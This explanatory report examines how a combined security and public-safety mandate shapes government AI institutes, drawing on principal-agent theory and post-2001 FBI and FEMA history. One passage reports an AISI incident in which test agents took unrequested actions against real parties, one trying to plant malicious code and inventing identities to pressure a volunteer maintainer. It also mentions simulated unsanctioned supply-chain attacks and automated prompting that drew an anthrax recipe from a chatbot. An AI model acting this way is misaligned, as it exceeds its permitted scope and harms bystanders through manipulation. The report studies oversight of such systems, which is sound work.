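# How mandate design shapes government AI safety institutes that combine security testing with public-safety work

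## What government AI institutes do, and the two purposes they serve

A government AI safety institute is a small body of technical experts, usually inside a ministry or agency, that tests advanced AI models, publishes research on their risks and advises ministers. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States set one up the same year. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched a network of such bodies. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

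Most government AI institutes cannot approve a model, ban one or demand a copy, and they are separate from the agencies that can fine a company or order a recall. The British institute (AISI) tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025). The American institute (CAISI) also works through voluntary agreements, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (CDO Magazine, 2026). Voluntary access can be interrupted. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days.

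Ministers do listen to the institutes. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a parliamentary committee a passage from a letter AISI had sent the day before. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view, which the institute called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee them.

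These are five of the institutes as they stood in December 2026:

| Country | Present name | Founded | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Cabinet Office |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
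| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | 2025 | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | 2026 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |

According to the UK government's July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, ministers broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the AI Security Institute (AISI) to the Cabinet Office. AISI's website still names the old department. It describes the institute's task as evaluating the risks AI poses "to national security and public safety", which is a dual mandate. A mandate here means the text and instructions that set out what a public body is for, what it must do and what it may not do.

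### One test, from access to report

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it to the public. In the process AISI has described publicly, the developer grants access, and AISI can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so its staff can see what the model can do without them.

Next, the testers decide what to look for. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes starting with a path to harm and working back to the test. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, for instance, the test prompts should read like an inexperienced person's, and testers may take them directly from recorded conversations.

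AISI starts with quick tests. Some are sets of questions, which a language model grades using marking schemes written by experts. Others are "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a write-up. If a score is worrying or surprising, staff spend another one to two weeks manually tailoring prompts and inventing new attacks for that model. If the model still looks like a large advance, AISI can add full red-teaming, where specialists play the attacker, and an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. This last stage can take several weeks.

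The three stages together take a month or more. An interviewee in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) said that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before launch and now get as little as five days. At the 2024 pace, five days is enough for the automated tests and little else, although AISI called those timings a pilot and may have become faster since.

In April 2026, for example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American developer Anthropic had announced but held back from the public because of its hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran the model on a simulated company network where a full takeover takes 32 steps and, by AISI's estimate, would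 take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulation had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI drew no conclusion about whether it could break into a well-defended system.

AISI published these findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, but much of its other work stays private. A New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026 describes staff sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for anthrax. The testers pass such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. AISI shares some of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

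Developers decide whether to release a model and do not need AISI's approval. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for a test to certify a model as safe. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. On 28 September, after the release, it reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

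### Two kinds of harm

Security evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone attack a state or its people, for example by making weapons or hacking a power grid. Public-safety work, which includes consumer protection, deals with harm to people who use AI or are affected by its ordinary use, such as a distressed teenager who talks to a chatbot every night and gets worse as a result.

| | The power grid (security evaluation) | The teenager (public-safety work) |
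|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | A hostile state, a criminal group or a lone attacker | The product itself, working as sold |
| Who suffers it | People who may never have touched the model | The user |
| How to measure it | The most the model can do, with its filters off | How often the model on sale does harm, with its filters on |
| Who needs the result | Security agencies, grid operators, the developer | Parents, schools, consumer regulators, the developer |
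| What can be published | Scores and warnings, without the method of attack | Nearly everything except personal data |

In practice, the two kinds of work differ most in how they measure risk. The AI Security Institute's closest test to an attack on the power grid is "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on the kind of industrial control technology that power plants use, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, but the institute found that a newer version then solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. That result is alarming because an attacker needs to succeed only once. A researcher would learn almost nothing about how a chatbot affects teenagers from ten conversations with it. Studying those effects requires evidence that a hacking test doesn't produce: long conversations with the version people use, some record of complaints and injuries, and a comparison with what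 distressed users would otherwise have done.

British ministers have nonetheless pointed to AISI on both. In November 2025 the government was asked in Parliament how it would get safeguards such as suicide prevention built into models. The minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lloyd, 2025), referred to AISI's role in building an evidence base on such risks. The institute studies how chatbots affect people. The AI Security Institute's running list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes research on persuasion and on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. But no title on the list up to October 2026 mentions suicide or self-harm.

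Security testing and public-safety work also differ somewhat in how much can be published. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute has argued for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding test sets on weapons or hacking and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. Public-safety findings seldom need such cuts, and they are much less useful if kept secret, because parents and schools cannot act on results that only ministries have seen.

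### Where the purposes overlap

Fraud does not fit neatly under either security or public safety, because the offender is a criminal, as in a security case, but the victim is an ordinary consumer. AI-made images of child sexual abuse raise the same problem. The British government put both under security in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the February 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that renamed the institute. It also set up a criminal misuse team at the institute to work with the Home Office. Other governments divide the subject differently. In a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led those on cyberattacks.

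Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, make the distinction even less clear, because sometimes nobody intends the harm. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament in 2025 that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI encountered such a case in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the agents had access to the open internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused.

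AISI found no resulting harm and urged caution in interpreting the episode. The filters were off, and in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the task as impossible by legitimate means. Still, the security test in effect produced a public-safety finding, because the agent targeted a bystander without an attacker directing it. An institute that did only security evaluation could have found the same behaviour. Its mandate would determine whether it told the public or only the developer and an intelligence agency.

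### "Safety" and "security"

The choice between "safety" and "security" is politically significant, and institutes have changed their names over it. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle defended "security" as closer to what most people would expect of such a body, and said its scientists were not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. People who want institutes to study discrimination see that as a loss. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with a list of things it would no longer focus on, unless it had done little work on them before.

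When the US Commerce Department renamed the American institute in 2025, it complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under cover of national security, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. In the same announcement, the department promised systems that would remain secure to "our national security standards". It therefore objected to national security as a justification for censorship and regulation, but kept it as a standard for AI systems.

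In December 2025 the international network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops "safety" without replacing it with "security". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Canada, Australia and Singapore have kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes. However, a name is weak evidence of what an institute does. For example, the Australian AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with the British AI Security Institute in May 2026 that includes cyberattacks among its subjects.

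### Four indicators of which purpose prevails

Better evidence comes from four places: the written scope, money and staff, published work, and control over priorities and publication.

Judged by written scope, one purpose dominates when the mandate omits the other, forbids it, or makes it optional while the first is a firm duty. AISI's stated task passes this test because it names both purposes. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six duties and directs the risk evaluations at "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It doesn't mention consumers, children or fraud, so CAISSI's stated task fails. Several of the duties serve neither purpose and instead concern American competitiveness, which can also push public safety aside. Written scope is also the easiest of the four to change, so a mandate that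 names both purposes proves little by itself.

Money and staff are harder to fake. A fair sign that one purpose dominates is that it takes most of the budget and specialists for more than one budget year, while the other has no team of its own. Britain has put £360 million into AISI, and CAISSI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, but neither figure shows how much goes to each purpose.

The test for published work is whether nearly all the reports serve one purpose for a year or more. On AISI's list for January to October 2026, nine titles contain the word "cyber", excluding one on fraud and cybercrime, and two posts are labelled as coming from the Human Influence team, which studies effects on users. The list leans clearly towards security, but not exclusively. The count probably understates the lean, because institutes are most likely to keep security results private.

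Who controls an institute matters most when its two purposes conflict. One purpose dominates when officials who answer only for it can set the work programme, or stop a report, without the agreement of anyone who answers for the other. In the British reshuffle of July 2026, AISI went to the Cabinet Office and online safety went to the culture department, so the ministers with the most direct interest in distressed teenagers no longer run the institute that tests chatbots.

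## Why work on one purpose can displace work on the other

An agency with two purposes can lose one of them in three ways. Its staff can shift their effort towards the other purpose while the mandate stays the same. The ministers or officials who direct the agency can rewrite the mandate. Or the government can move the work to another body, which may not continue it.

Economists have mostly studied how effort shifts from one task to another. They call it crowding out when the shift happens because rewards or pressure for the other task have grown. The standard account is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In it, a "principal", such as an employer or a minister, hires an "agent" but can't observe the work directly, and so rewards whatever is measurable. Earlier models gave the agent a single task, and the only question was how strong the reward should be.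 When the agent has several tasks, the reward also affects which ones get attention.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is the American dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

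### A model with two tasks

Suppose an AI institute divides its effort between security evaluation, *s*, and public-safety work, *p*. Each unit of effort earns a reward, b_s for security and b_p for public safety. In a company the reward would be pay. Public agencies face blunter incentives, which *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) describes in applying the theory to American federal agencies. Legislators can summon agency heads to unpleasant hearings, cut or raise budgets, and widen or narrow an agency's jurisdiction. A president can block an agency's initiatives or dismiss its political appointees.

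The institute chooses *s* and *p* to make this sum as large as possible:

b_s·s + b_p·p − ½s² − ½p² − k·s·p

The first two terms are the rewards. The squared terms are the burden of effort, which grows faster than effort because staff do the easy work first. The last term links the two tasks, so that work on one makes the other harder if k is positive and easier if k is negative.

The institute adds security effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when b_s = s + k·p. For public-safety effort the condition is b_p = p + k·s. Solving the two equations together gives

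s = (b_s − k·b_p) / (1 − k²)

p = (b_p − k·b_s) / (1 − k²)

for any k between −1 and 1, as long as neither answer is negative. The table keeps the public-safety reward at 1 and raises only the security reward.

| k | Security reward | Security effort | Public-safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (tasks compete) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0 (no link) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
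| 0 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| −0.25 (tasks help each other) | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| −0.25 | 1.5 | 1.87 | 1.47 |

With k at 0.5, raising the security reward from 1 to 1.5 halves public-safety effort, even though the reward for public-safety work is unchanged. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so a minister who counted only tests and reports would conclude that the institute had become more productive. Public-safety work stops once the security reward reaches b_p/k, which is 2 in this example.

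A minister could prevent the loss by also raising the reward for public-safety work. With the security reward at 1.5, raising the public-safety reward from 1 to 1.25 brings public-safety effort back to 0.67. But this works only if the minister can see public-safety work.

At k = 1 the formulas no longer apply, because the cost depends only on total effort. The institute then puts all its effort into whichever task is rewarded more, even if the difference is tiny. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this extreme case for most of their results, so those results probably exaggerate the conflict in an organisation whose tasks share some methods.

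### What k means in a testing laboratory

Work on one purpose displaces more work on the other when both draw on the same staff and computing. An engineer who spends a month building a simulated company network can't spend that month reading long conversations between chatbots and distressed users. Similarly, if a developer gives testers five days with an unreleased model, a hacking test and a study of effects on users have to share those days. A hiring freeze makes the conflict worse, and separate funds for each kind of work ease it.

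Work on one purpose displaces less work on the other when the two share methods. The same automated prompting software can test whether a model gives out anthrax recipes or whether it flatters users. Staff who learn how a model behaves in one kind of test will waste less time on the next. The British institute's July 2026 hacking exercise produced a public-safety finding as a by-product.

A real laboratory has both effects, and k is their net effect. In a single month, k is probably positive because staff and computers are fixed. Over several years, it could fall as the institute hires people and its teams reuse each other's tools.

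Whether one task displaces another depends on the effort they require. Two studies can compete for the same engineer even if they are much more useful together than apart, for example if one shows that a chatbot can manipulate people and the other shows how fraudsters would use it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution, the best rewards depend on whether work on one task makes the other harder or easier, not on whether the tasks raise each other's value. A minister who argues that safety and security are inseparable may be right about their value, but that does not protect the weaker task.

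### Why hard-to-measure work loses

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal sees the agent's effort plus some random error. People dislike being judged on luck and need compensation for it, so a strong reward based on a noisy measure is expensive. If the tasks don't affect each other and effort costs what it does in the example above, the best reward for a task is

B / (1 + r·σ²)

where B is the value of a unit of the work, r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

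Suppose both kinds of work are worth 1 and r is also 1. If hacking tests have an error variance of 0.1, the best reward for them is 0.91. If studies of harm to users have an error variance of 4, the best reward is 0.2. The institute then puts less than a quarter as much effort into protecting users as into hacking tests. These variances are invented, but it is realistic for the second to be larger. A hacking test has a score, whereas harm to teenagers has many causes besides chatbots, so it is hard to credit an institute with reducing it. Biber gives the example of a forest manager that cleans up its own land along a stream that its neighbours keep polluting.

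If nobody can measure public-safety work, a minister can encourage it only by changing the reward for security work. Assuming that security tests measure effort perfectly, the best reward is B_s − k·B_p, where B_s and B_p are the values of security and public-safety work, and k is the amount of public-safety work that each unit of security work displaces. When both kinds of work are worth 1 and k is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5, half the value of security work. When k is −0.25, it is 1.25, more than the value of security work, because more security work then also increases public-safety work. The calculation assumes that staff do some public-safety work without a reward, out of interest or professional pride.

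The best reward for measurable work can even be zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home renovation in which the owner can measure delays but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for finishing on time. Similarly, if an institute's superiors regarded unmeasured work with users as essential, they would do better without targets for the number of hacking tests, even though such targets are easy to set and check.

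The supporting evidence in the 1991 article comes from private companies. Among electronics firms, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no incentive pay, while franchisees of the same chains kept at least 90% of sales. This is evidence that employers use weaker incentives when part of a job is hard to measure. It doesn't show directly that staff in a government agency shift effort between tasks.

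Biber argues that the theory also applies to agencies because they do respond to rewards, even blunt ones. In this version, an agency will neglect a goal that is both hard to measure and in conflict with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even when staff are neither lazy nor influenced by industry. They may want exactly what the legislature wants, but the legislature can't be sure of that, so it still relies on what it can measure.

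### Culture can outlast a change of mandate

In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) argued that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks, the work its staff must do well for the agency to function. Official goals are often too broad to guide staff. In a LessWrong review, davekasten gives Wilson's example of an agency told to promote "the long-range security and well-being of the United States". A mandate to protect "national security and public safety" isn't much more specific, so an institute's staff are likely to take their sense of purpose from the tests they run every day.

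Wilson saw advantages in a clear mission, which attracts specialists and helps them recognize good work. According to Tirole's *Socially Responsible Agencies* (2023), he concluded that agencies should mostly resist new tasks that differ from their core work or compete with it. The drawback of a clear mission is that staff may stop noticing anything outside it. Kettl's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) reads Wilson's book partly as a warning to administrators about that narrow vision.

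Biber retells Wilson's example of the FBI, which long preferred investigating bank robberies and kidnappings to investigating drug trafficking and organised crime. Robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, and drug and organised crime cases brought a risk of corruption and scandal. Biber adds that agencies pay less than private employers and can rarely offer large bonuses, so they use their mission to recruit people. An AI institute that competes with developers for engineers has the same problem. If it attracts them with the chance to find dangerous capabilities, it will employ many people who want to do that and fewer who want to study complaints about chatbots.

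Biber's longest example is the US Forest Service, which began by managing forests for timber and protecting water supplies. In 1960 Congress told it to manage the forests for recreation and wildlife as well, and in 1976 added requirements on soil, scenery and species diversity. Logging on its land nonetheless kept increasing through the late 1970s and 1980s. Most new recruits were trained foresters, and the service judged them partly by whether they met their timber quotas. When biologists warned that logging threatened the spotted owl, the service was slow to collect information about the bird. Its priorities shifted in the later 1980s and the 1990s, partly because it had hired people from other professions.

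Culture was one of several causes. The Reagan administration and the congressional committees that funded the service wanted more timber, and timber sales supplied part of the service's budget. The effects of professional habit and political pressure can't be separated in this case, but it does show that adding a purpose to a statute may have little effect for well over a decade.

An organisation's culture also depends partly on its history. In *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance*, Besley and Persson modelled how culture and structure shape each other over time, and found that two organisations with the same technology and conditions can settle into different cultures. If the model applies to AI institutes, the first few dozen people a government hires may matter as much as the mandate they work under.

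### Unclear missions

Officials seldom receive bonuses, but they care what superiors and future employers think of their ability. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998) modeled this motive in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* and found that having several missions weakens officials' incentives. Roughly, success on one of many tasks is less convincing evidence of talent, so extra effort does less for an official's career.

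Tirole later summarised the finding as "grasp all, lose all", because adding tasks typically reduces an agency's total effort. In the two-task model above, a higher reward for security increased total effort and shifted it towards security. In this model, by contrast, the agency may do less of everything. An institute with a dual mandate could therefore do poorly on public safety without doing any better on security.

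Dewatripont and colleagues found that incentives are even weaker when a mission is "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders don't know which mission the agency is pursuing. An institute with few security findings can say it was concentrating on users, and vice versa. Superiors respond by giving such agencies less autonomy. This is a particular problem for an AI institute, because the officials who step in to set its priorities may be accountable for only one of its two purposes.

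An agency's older purpose can also be displaced. Tirole warns of "mission substitution", in which an agency takes on new duties without enough new money and diverts resources from its original work. This is most likely when the new duties are a high priority for politicians who influence the careers of the agency's leaders. *Discretionary Authority and Prioritizing in Government Agencies* (Schinkel, Tóth and Tuinstra, 2014) examines a related motive, using a model in which the agency head cares about both the benefit to society and the agency's public image, which depends partly on high-profile cases.

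Publicity can favour either purpose. The press covers a model that takes over a simulated company network, and it also covers a child's death after months of conversation with a chatbot. The theory predicts that work will shift toward whichever purpose gains in rewards, and in AI institutes that has not always been the same purpose. Its only general reason to expect security work to displace public-safety work is that security results are usually easier to measure.

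### What the model leaves out

The two-task model explains why staff shift effort, but it takes the rewards and the list of tasks as given, so it cannot explain why a minister raises one reward or deletes a task. A minister might delete public-safety work because of an election, a trade dispute or a belief that government should not judge what chatbots say. That could happen even if k is negative, meaning that dropping public-safety work would make security testing harder.

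Wilson's *Bureaucracy* is more helpful here. It argues that government agencies serve goals they did not choose, and that legislatures, courts, politicians and interest groups largely control their revenue and staffing. Managers therefore pay more attention to these constraints than to the agency's tasks. On this view, it is ordinary for an agency's mandate to be rewritten.

Holmstrom and Milgrom offer one possible reason to forbid a task. If an employee's main job is hard to measure, the employer may ban side activities to keep the employee's attention on it, and may even ban the more valuable of two activities because it is more distracting. A minister could use this argument to justify a narrower mandate. But the side activities in their model, such as personal phone calls at work, benefit only the employee. Protecting the public from a harmful product benefits other people, and the model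 does not include what they would lose under a ban.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two identical workers should give one all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other all the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker rewards. Their theory can explain why a government might want to separate tasks by moving some to another body, but it can't predict whether a new agency will have the engineers, money or access to models that the old one had. A government could stop doing public-safety testing even though one of its agencies was still formally responsible for it.

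The three routes also leave different evidence. When staff shift effort, the written scope stays the same while budgets, teams and publications change over months or years. A rewritten mandate usually has a date and a minister's name. When work moves to another body, that body's budget and reports show whether the work survived.

When an agency shifts effort from one purpose to another, it can be hard to tell whether its superiors chose the shift. Biber asks whether neglecting a goal is a problem if the legislature accepts the neglect. The committees that funded the Forest Service encouraged logging while the law still listed wildlife among the agency's purposes. A minister can likewise use money and praise to steer an AI institute, getting most of the effect of a rewritten mandate without having to defend a new text in public.

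### Biber's remedies

An agency could solve the problem by measuring the neglected work better, but Biber doubts this will happen often. Some goals are partly subjective, such as the beauty of a landscape, and others are too expensive to track. In the 1980s, one researcher estimated that fully tracking yearly changes in a single bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Staff who believe in the main mission also have little reason to look for evidence that they are neglecting another one.

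So the remedies mostly have to come from outside the agency:

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take decisions back | The legislature decides the most contested questions itself | It loses the time it saved by creating the agency |
| Split the agency | Each conflicting goal gets its own body | Closely related tasks still need coordination |
| Change the culture | New procedures force the agency to study the neglected goal and hire people who understand it | Those people may have no influence |
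| Let another agency comment ("agency as lobbyist") | A body that cares about the neglected goal gives its opinion on decisions | The first agency can ignore it |
| Let another agency block decisions ("agency as regulator") | That body enforces a minimum standard | Delay, lawsuits and demands on superiors' time |

In the two-task model, splitting an agency moves k towards zero because the tasks no longer share staff. Changing the agency's culture increases the reward staff themselves find in public-safety work. An outside agency that comments on decisions supplies information that makes this work easier to measure, and one that can block decisions sets a minimum level for it. Biber concludes that, in general, stricter outside checks are more likely to protect a neglected goal but cost more to run.

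The evidence is mixed on whether hiring new kinds of specialists changes an agency's culture. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to write environmental impact statements before major projects. Biber suggests that the biologists and other specialists hired to write them may have changed the agencies more than the documents did. Several academics praised the Army Corps of Engineers for adapting well, but some agencies put the new staff in isolated units or paid consultants to write the statements. A public-safety team added to a security institute could likewise change the institute or end up isolated within it, depending on whether the team has a say in choosing the tests.

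### The case for combining both purposes

Splitting an agency helps only if its tasks compete. When they do, with k at 0.5 and both rewards at 1, separation raises effort on each task from 0.67 to 1. When the tasks support each other, with k at −0.25, separation lowers effort on each from 1.33 to 1, because neither body can build on the other's work. The gain in the first case also depends on each body having its own staff and enough money. If both draw on one fixed budget, they compete for money at the finance ministry instead.

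Shared expertise is therefore the best argument for one institute. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of their skills are useful for both purposes. Biber makes a similar point about public land, where it would be "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same ground. They would need constant coordination, and a new agency to coordinate them would have to deal with all the same conflicting goals. Separate institutes could face a similar problem when testers have only a few days with an unreleased model.

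Another reason is access, since developers cooperate voluntarily and may be more willing to share an unreleased model with one trusted body than with several. Tirole describes a related problem. When many agencies pursue climate goals, companies have to guess what each agency wants, and nobody is clearly responsible for the result. A single institute reduces these problems for developers, but it leaves the government with no second source of information if relations break down.

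The record of failed agencies is weaker evidence against combining purposes than it might appear. According to a Cato Institute review, Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail* examines the American offshore drilling regulator before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Federal Reserve, and the Japanese agency that both promoted and oversaw nuclear power. All three had several duties. But practically every federal agency in the United States has several duties, as Biber points out, so such agencies would make up most of any list of failures whether or not the combination was to blame.

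One institute can also settle trade-offs that would otherwise go back and forth between ministries, such as whether to publish a weakness that parents should know about but criminals could exploit. Tirole accepts that a single agency resolves such conflicts more easily, but he and Dewatripont have argued that separate agencies, each advocating one goal, can work better if someone such as a prime minister decides between them. Their argument has some force for AI institutes. If the head of a combined institute is accountable only for security, they can settle a dispute over publication before anyone outside knows about it, whereas two agencies that disagree have to take the dispute to a minister.

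## What happened when older agencies took on national security

Government AI institutes have existed for only three years, which is too short to show whether a dual mandate lasts, so this section looks at older agencies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government gave a larger national-security role to several bodies that already protected the public from crime, storms and accidents. Auditors and congressional investigators closely studied two of them, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

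### The FBI after September 2001

In May 2002 the FBI's director issued a list of ten priorities, with terrorism first and foreign espionage second. Public corruption came fourth, civil rights fifth and violent crime eighth. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* (2004), field offices were then told to concentrate on the most serious crimes in their areas, starting with any linked to terrorism. The FBI still had the broadest jurisdiction of any federal law enforcement agency.

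The FBI planned to move agents from crime to terrorism, but nearly twice as many moved as planned. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Reprioritization Efforts* (2005) compares the 2000 and 2004 fiscal years. Planned posts for traditional crime, such as drugs, robbery and fraud, fell by 1,143, while the number of agents doing this work fell by 2,190, or about a third. Field offices had orders to address every terrorism matter, and they diverted agents whenever one came up.

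| Type of crime | Agents, 2000 | Agents, 2004 | Cases opened, 2000 | Cases opened, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crimes | 1,641 | 1,335 | 17,402 | 10,463 |
| Violent crimes | 1,257 | 890 | 32,535 | 17,299 |
| Civil rights | 162 | 122 | 2,675 | 1,566 |
| Integrity in government | 744 | 547 | 2,491 | 1,438 |
| All traditional crime | 6,664 | 4,474 | 62,782 | 34,451 |

The clearest example in the table is civil rights. The FBI allotted 153 agents to it in both years, but the number doing the work fell by a quarter. Anyone who read only the priority list and the staffing plan would have thought civil rights work was safe.

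The number of cases the FBI opened is a poorer guide to its work on crime than the number of agents it assigned. The FBI said it was concentrating on large drug-trafficking organisations instead of low-level dealers, and a squad that makes this change can open half as many cases and do as much good. A rising case count can also hide a loss of agents. In 2003 the FBI opened 485 more bank robbery cases than in 2000, with 26% fewer agents to work on them.

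The FBI made its deepest cuts in investigations of small frauds. The number of agents working on frauds of under $100,000 against banks and other financial institutions fell from 111 in 2000 to 20 in 2004. Over the same period, the FBI assigned more agents to corporate fraud, its top priority in financial crime.

Whether other agencies filled the gap depended on the crime. The FBI sent federal prosecutors 1,593 fewer drug cases in 2004 than in 2000. The Drug Enforcement Administration and the federal firearms bureau together sent 558 more, but customs and immigration investigators sent 849 fewer, and the total fell by 10%. The US Marshals said they could handle their extra fugitive cases. The auditors found that no other agency had made up much of the difference for small bank frauds. Local police often lacked the money, expertise or legal authority.

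*FBI Transformation* (August 2004), by GAO, the congressional audit office, called the data on traditional crime enforcement inconclusive. The Inspector General's survey of local police also gives some support to the view that little harm was done. Of the 1,265 agencies that replied, only 9% reported harm to their white-collar investigations, and 11% reported a benefit. Officials were more negative in interviews, although the auditors had chosen some of them because their survey answers mentioned an effect. But because the survey asked police about their own work, it would barely capture frauds that nobody investigated.

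The FBI's work on crime declined in two of the three ways. Its director rewrote the priorities, and field offices then shifted more effort away from crime than the plan required. Other agencies took on work mostly by default, without new funding.

Much of this could happen in an AI institute. Testers can switch tasks as easily as FBI agents can, and a standing order never to delay a security test would likewise pull them off public-safety work. The FBI's timekeeping system let auditors compare planned work with actual work. After the auditors pointed out declines in health care fraud and public corruption work, the FBI produced evidence that both had recovered in 2005. Auditors could check an AI institute the same way if it recorded its hours by purpose.

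The comparison has limits. The FBI was responding to an attack that killed nearly 3,000 people, and no AI institute has faced pressure on that scale. The FBI could also leave drug cases to agencies with their own investigators and powers. If an AI institute dropped its public-safety work, there might be no comparable agency to take it over.

### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

President Carter created FEMA in 1979 by merging five agencies, some of which planned for nuclear war and others for floods and earthquakes. *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization* (Hogue and Bea, 2006) describes how the agency's focus first moved away from security. In 1992 Hurricane Andrew left thousands of Floridians homeless, and some searched for food and water for days. The next year a government review called for FEMA to shift resources from preparing for nuclear war to preparing for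 all disasters. Its new director, James Lee Witt, abolished the directorate for national-security emergencies. By 2000 researchers were citing FEMA as a model of how to turn an agency around. Witt also made other changes during this period, so the narrower security role may not fully explain the improvement.

The balance moved back after 2001. Before the September 11 attacks, a national commission had argued that putting FEMA at the centre of a homeland security agency would make FEMA better at responding to disasters. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, and FEMA joined it in 2003. But the law moved FEMA's terrorism training and preparedness work to a different part of the department, as the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of FEMA to the Department of Homeland Security* noted at the time. Later in 2003 Tom Ridge, the first secretary, moved most grants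 for state and local governments there too. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, objected that this would separate the people who planned for disasters from the people who responded to them, but Ridge overruled him.

Hurricane Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. *A Failure of Initiative*, a House select committee's 2006 report on the response, found that about 500 of FEMA's roughly 2,500 posts were vacant and that eight of its ten regional directors were serving in an acting role. FEMA's emergency response teams, which set up a joint command with state officials at a disaster, had lost their funding after 2002 and stopped training together. In June 2004, FEMA's senior field officers had warned its head, Michael Brown, that the teams were not ready.

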